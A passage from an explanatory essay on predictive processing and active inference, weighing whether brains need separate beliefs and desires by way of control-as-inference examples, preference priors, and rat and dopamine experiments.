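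This is a good objection to using the belief about the arm's position as the goal, but the one-joint agent also has a prior expectation of being at 1. If the precision of its senses is 9, it believes that its arm is at 0.1, which is nearly right, and the arm still starts moving at a speed of 0.9. The agent can therefore monitor its arm and move it at the same time, as long as evidence about the arm can't revise the expectation. But an expectation that evidence can't revise has the direction of fit of a desire. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the motor system may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and object only to the claim that no level distinguishes them.

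Many theorists of the predictive brain hold that people perceive whatever their best current hypothesis predicts. Klein argues that, on this view, a person who reaches for a cup by predicting that their hand is already there should hallucinate the hand on the cup, which he calls absurd. He thinks predictions about actions would work better than predictions about goal states, because they would let the organism accurately represent both the problem and its progress.

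Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe another of Klein's arguments, about learning new values. To get a thirsty person to the tap, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to survive long periods of thirst without a drink. But it also has to change as soon as the person learns that the water is contaminated. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't make the prediction both that persistent and that quick to change, so the person would need a huge list of exceptions to cover every situation. A person whose desires are separate from their beliefs can just come to want tap water less.

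The example is weaker than it looks, because the person can hold fixed the prediction that they will be healthy and not thirsty, rather than the prediction that they will drink from the tap. They can then use the fact that the tap water is contaminated to infer that they will open a bottle. The probabilities also don't have to be written as a list of exceptions. The exponential formula turns a sum of costs into a product of probabilities, so twenty costs become twenty factors, and nobody has to list the million or so combinations of twenty yes-or-no conditions.

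Klein's argument works better when the goal itself changes. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters may find the taste disgusting for years, even if they know that a virus caused the illness. Their opinion of oysters as food hasn't changed, but they no longer want them.

### Replies from defenders

Andy Clark, a philosopher who co-wrote two of the replies to the dark-room objection, answers in *Beyond desire* (2020) that the general worry is "fundamentally misplaced". He describes desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, and some of those predictions can bring about actions. A single kind of state then serves as both belief and desire. According to Junker and colleagues, a desire on Clark's account gets its force from the precision of the prediction.

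*Desire and motivation in predictive processing* argues that feelings help set the precision of an agent's predictions as circumstances change. On this view, the agent therefore experiences its surroundings through its desires, as full of things that invite action.

This may describe motivation well, but it changes what precision means. Precision is supposed to measure reliability. A starving animal's prediction that it is well fed keeps being wrong, so a statistician would give it less weight as the hours pass, but the theory requires the animal to give it more. A weight that rises with need measures how much an error matters to the agent, as the weights in a cost function do. Junker and colleagues add that defenders must explain how the brain sets precision without a homunculus, an inner agent who adjusts it to suit its wishes.

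### A goal that distorts the forecast

When an agent uses one calculation for both goals and forecasts, its goals can change what it thinks will happen. Suppose a safe act gives a reward of −1, while a risky act gives 0 or −5 with equal odds. The expected rewards are −1 and −2.5. An agent that plans by control as inference assumes it has succeeded, weights each outcome by $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, and infers which act it took.

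| | Safe act | Risky act |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −1 | −2.5 |
| Average of $e^r$ | 0.368 | 0.503 |
| Probability after conditioning on success | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| $e$ raised to the expected reward | 0.368 | 0.082 |
| Probability with the odds held fixed | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If both acts start out equally likely, the agent favours the risky one, with a probability of 0.58. It also becomes 99 per cent sure that the risky act would turn out well, because nearly all of that act's weight of 0.503 comes from the good outcome.

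Free energy shows where the optimism comes from. Let $p(o)$ be the real odds of the risky act's outcomes and $q(o)$ the agent's belief about them. The free energy of taking the act is

$$D_{KL}\big(q(o)\,\|\,p(o)\big) - E_q[r(o)]$$

If the agent keeps to the real odds, the divergence is 0 and the expected loss is 2.5. If it is 99 per cent sure of the good outcome, the divergence is 0.65 and the expected loss only 0.03, for a total of 0.69. The safe act scores 1. The agent therefore reduces its free energy by changing its forecast, which ought to match the world, to match its goal.

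The repair is to hold the world's dynamics fixed during inference. Sergey Levine sets it out in his tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). The agent may adjust its distribution over actions, $q(a)$, but its beliefs about the outcomes of each action must stay at $p(o|a)$. What remains to minimise is

$$\sum_a q(a)\Big[\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} - E_{p(o|a)}[r(o)]\Big]$$

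and the solution is

$$q(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{E_{p(o|a)}[r(o)]}$$

The agent now averages the rewards before taking the exponential, so a small chance of a very good outcome no longer dominates. It gives the safe act a probability of 0.82 and still gives the risky act a 50% chance of going badly.

The difference grows with the size of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards raises the unrepaired agent's probability of taking the risky act to 0.79 and the repaired agent's probability of taking the safe act to 0.95.

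The repair works because it stops the agent's rewards from affecting its forecast. Evidence then changes the forecast but not the rewards, so the two look very much like beliefs and desires.

### Preferences in a table of their own

In current active inference, an agent that scores plans by expected free energy similarly keeps its forecast separate from its preference prior. In the example, let the preference prior be proportional to $e^r$ and the precision of plan selection be 1. If the modeller treats the risky act's result as noise, the agent takes the safe act with probability 0.82, as the repaired agent does. If the result reveals a hidden state, the risky act gets an information bonus of 0.693 nats, which lowers the safe act's probability to 0.69. In both cases, the agent's forecast for the risky act stays at even odds.

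Junker and colleagues trace this design to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, and argue that two theories now share one name. In what they call the optimistic version, the agent has stubborn predictions of favourable outcomes and acts to make them true. In the preference version, the agent keeps what it knows about observations and transitions in the tables $A$ and $B$, and its preferences in a third table, $C$.

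To show that the preference version contains desires, Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue everywhere. Its entries in $C$ don't change, so it still prefers red. They argue that $C$ acts as a desire because it guides the choice of plans and doesn't change when beliefs about the environment do.

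Some of the theory's leading proponents describe the same table differently. In their textbook *Active Inference* (2022), Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston write that the agent's preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what it expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here only means a probability distribution, and that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. This seems right, because an agent whose fixed $C$ favors red does nothing to correct it after a thousand hours of blue, even though $C$ would be a terrible forecast by then.

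The agent's distribution over plans can more reasonably be called a belief. It predicts what the agent will do, and the prediction tends to come true because the agent acts on it. But the agent computes that distribution from scores that already include $C$, so calling it a belief doesn't remove the preferences.

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, questions the step that turns preferences into probabilities. A person born into poverty may expect to lack basic goods without wanting to. Defenders of this step usually answer that evolution made us expect good states. Gershman remarks that, whether or not this is reasonable, a theorist who is free to choose the probabilities to fit the utilities may be doing "Bayesian decision theory in disguise".

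His mathematics also shows what happens when an agent scores plans without separate preferences. If the agent's own forecast takes the place of the preference prior, expected surprise becomes

$$-\sum_o Q(o|\mathbf a)\ln Q(o|\mathbf a)$$

which is the entropy of the forecast. A certain reward of −1 and a certain reward of −5 both score zero. Apart from its interest in information, the agent only cares how predictable the outcome is. It needs a second distribution to care which outcome it gets.

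Putting preferences in a separate table doesn't guarantee that they stay separate from expectations. To like one thing and expect another, an agent also needs different rules for learning the two. The red-preferring agent would come to prefer blue if it learned its preferences by counting what it observes, as in the scheme by Sajid and colleagues. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a diner who orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that spaghetti is their favourite food. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal came to seek out the obstacles.

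Where the rules differ, the agent has an internal cost in the relevant sense, because it stores a ranking of outcomes that it uses to choose actions and that evidence about the world doesn't change. Taking the negative logarithm of the entries in $C$ turns the ranking into ordinary costs. Yon and colleagues expected something like this when they suggested that separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might bring back the distinction between belief and desire. They said they would welcome that, but thought it would mean giving up part of the hope of explaining animals and viruses by the same principle.

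### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

Suppose two programs must each choose between the safe act and the risky one. The first forecasts the outcomes, calculates the expected rewards, and draws an act with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The second converts its rewards into a belief about what it will do, with the same probabilities. It then draws an act and predicts the sensations of performing it, and its reflexes make the prediction true. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell which program is which.

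A third program would aim to avoid prediction error itself, and plan ahead to make its future sensations more predictable. It might read a textbook so that fewer things surprise it, or shut itself in a dark room. People sometimes describe both the second and third programs as "minimising prediction error", but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The spinal reflexes in Friston's account of movement, for instance, would support the second program at most. They don't show that an animal chooses its goals to reduce surprise.

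An online essay, *Predictive coding and motor control*, gives an example of what a mechanism might add. It proposes that one pattern of activity in the cortex can both predict the feeling of a wiggling toe and send the commands that wiggle it. When a masseuse moves the toe, a different pattern predicts the wiggling but sends no commands. If this is right, a prediction's direction of fit depends on its connections, which researchers could look for.

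The essay also suggests how the brain could learn such patterns without deceiving itself. The brain would try many combinations of predictions and commands and discard those whose predictions repeatedly fail, leaving predictions that come true when the brain acts on them. That would reduce Klein's worry about hallucination for simple movements, but it doesn't explain why the person wants to wiggle the toe.

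### Changing what an outcome is worth

Experimenters can learn more than an observer by changing the value of an outcome without changing how to obtain it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in 1981. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the experimenters returned the lever, it no longer produced food, and the rats made ill after eating the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

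Because the lever produced nothing during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing it brought nasty food. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new distaste for the food it used to deliver. Yon and colleagues cite later work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that similarly explains goal-directed action with separate associations between an action and its outcome and between the outcome and its value.

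Longer training changes the result. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had made 500 did not. The usual explanation is that pressing had become a habit, which the rats carried out without considering the outcome. So an animal may consider how much it values the outcome when it takes one action but not another, and a single theory of all its behaviour could be wrong about both kinds of action.

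In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reversed a preference in rats. The rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they shrank away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they hadn't tasted the salty water since becoming short of sodium. They still knew that the lever predicted salty water, but now they wanted the water.

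This result counts against any theory in which animals learn preferences only by counting past outcomes, because the rats had only ever experienced the salt as unpleasant. It is compatible with active inference if the preference prior depends on the state of the body. It doesn't show whether the rat's brain represents the craving as a reward for salt or as an expectation of normal sodium levels, since either would lead the rat to the lever.

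People can also feel motivated to do things that they don't believe will benefit them. Yon and colleagues cite studies of addiction in which people expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. They add that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. Proponents of a theory with a single kind of prediction have to explain how someone can strongly predict taking the drug while predicting no benefit from it. Those who favor a simple cost function also have to explain why these people pursue outcomes that they don't expect to enjoy.

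### What dopamine signals

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that the brain uses in learning and motivation, and the two camps disagree about what it signals. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired in response to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come after the cue, the neurons fired less at the moment it was due.

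Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves this way, the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $V$ is the value function. Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1. An unexpected cue raises the value from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the juice arrives, this reward cancels the fall in value from 1 to 0, and the error is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. If dopamine carries this signal, the brain contains something close to the value function of optimal control. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, notes that it is often easier to judge a solution than to produce one, so a brain may be able to learn efficiently from such a signal even though it carries very little information.

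Friston and colleagues propose instead that dopamine signals the precision of the agent's beliefs about its plans, the $\gamma$ in the formula for choosing them. A cue that promises juice makes the agent more confident that its plan will lead to a preferred outcome. Fully expected juice doesn't change that confidence, and the absence of expected juice lowers it. The proposal can therefore account for the same three responses.

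Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues, including Friston, used brain scans in 2015 to test the idea that dopamine signals precision, the agent's confidence in its plans. Participants chose whether to accept a small offer or wait for a larger one that might never come. Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons followed the changes in precision that an active inference model predicted. This gives the idea some support, but the scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine. Confidence about getting what one wants also tends to rise with expected reward, which makes the two signals hard to separate. Even if the signal is precision, the brain would still have to represent preferences somewhere, because the agent's confidence depends on how well its plans satisfy them.

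A 2017 study by Melissa Sharpe and colleagues is hard to explain with a simple version of the reward account. Rats first learned, without any reward, that one neutral cue followed another. The experimenters then added a third cue. Rats would normally have learned little about it, because the first cue already predicted the second. But when the experimenters used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons at the right moment, the rats learned that the third cue also predicted the second. Later, after the second cue had come to predict food, the rats looked for food when they met the third cue.

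The dopamine had apparently helped the rats learn which event follows which. A signal that only attached value to cues wouldn't explain this, and neither the original reward account nor the precision account obviously predicts it. After Sharpe and colleagues paired the food with illness, the rats looked for it less in response to the added cue. Their behaviour depended both on knowing that the cue led to food and on still wanting the food.
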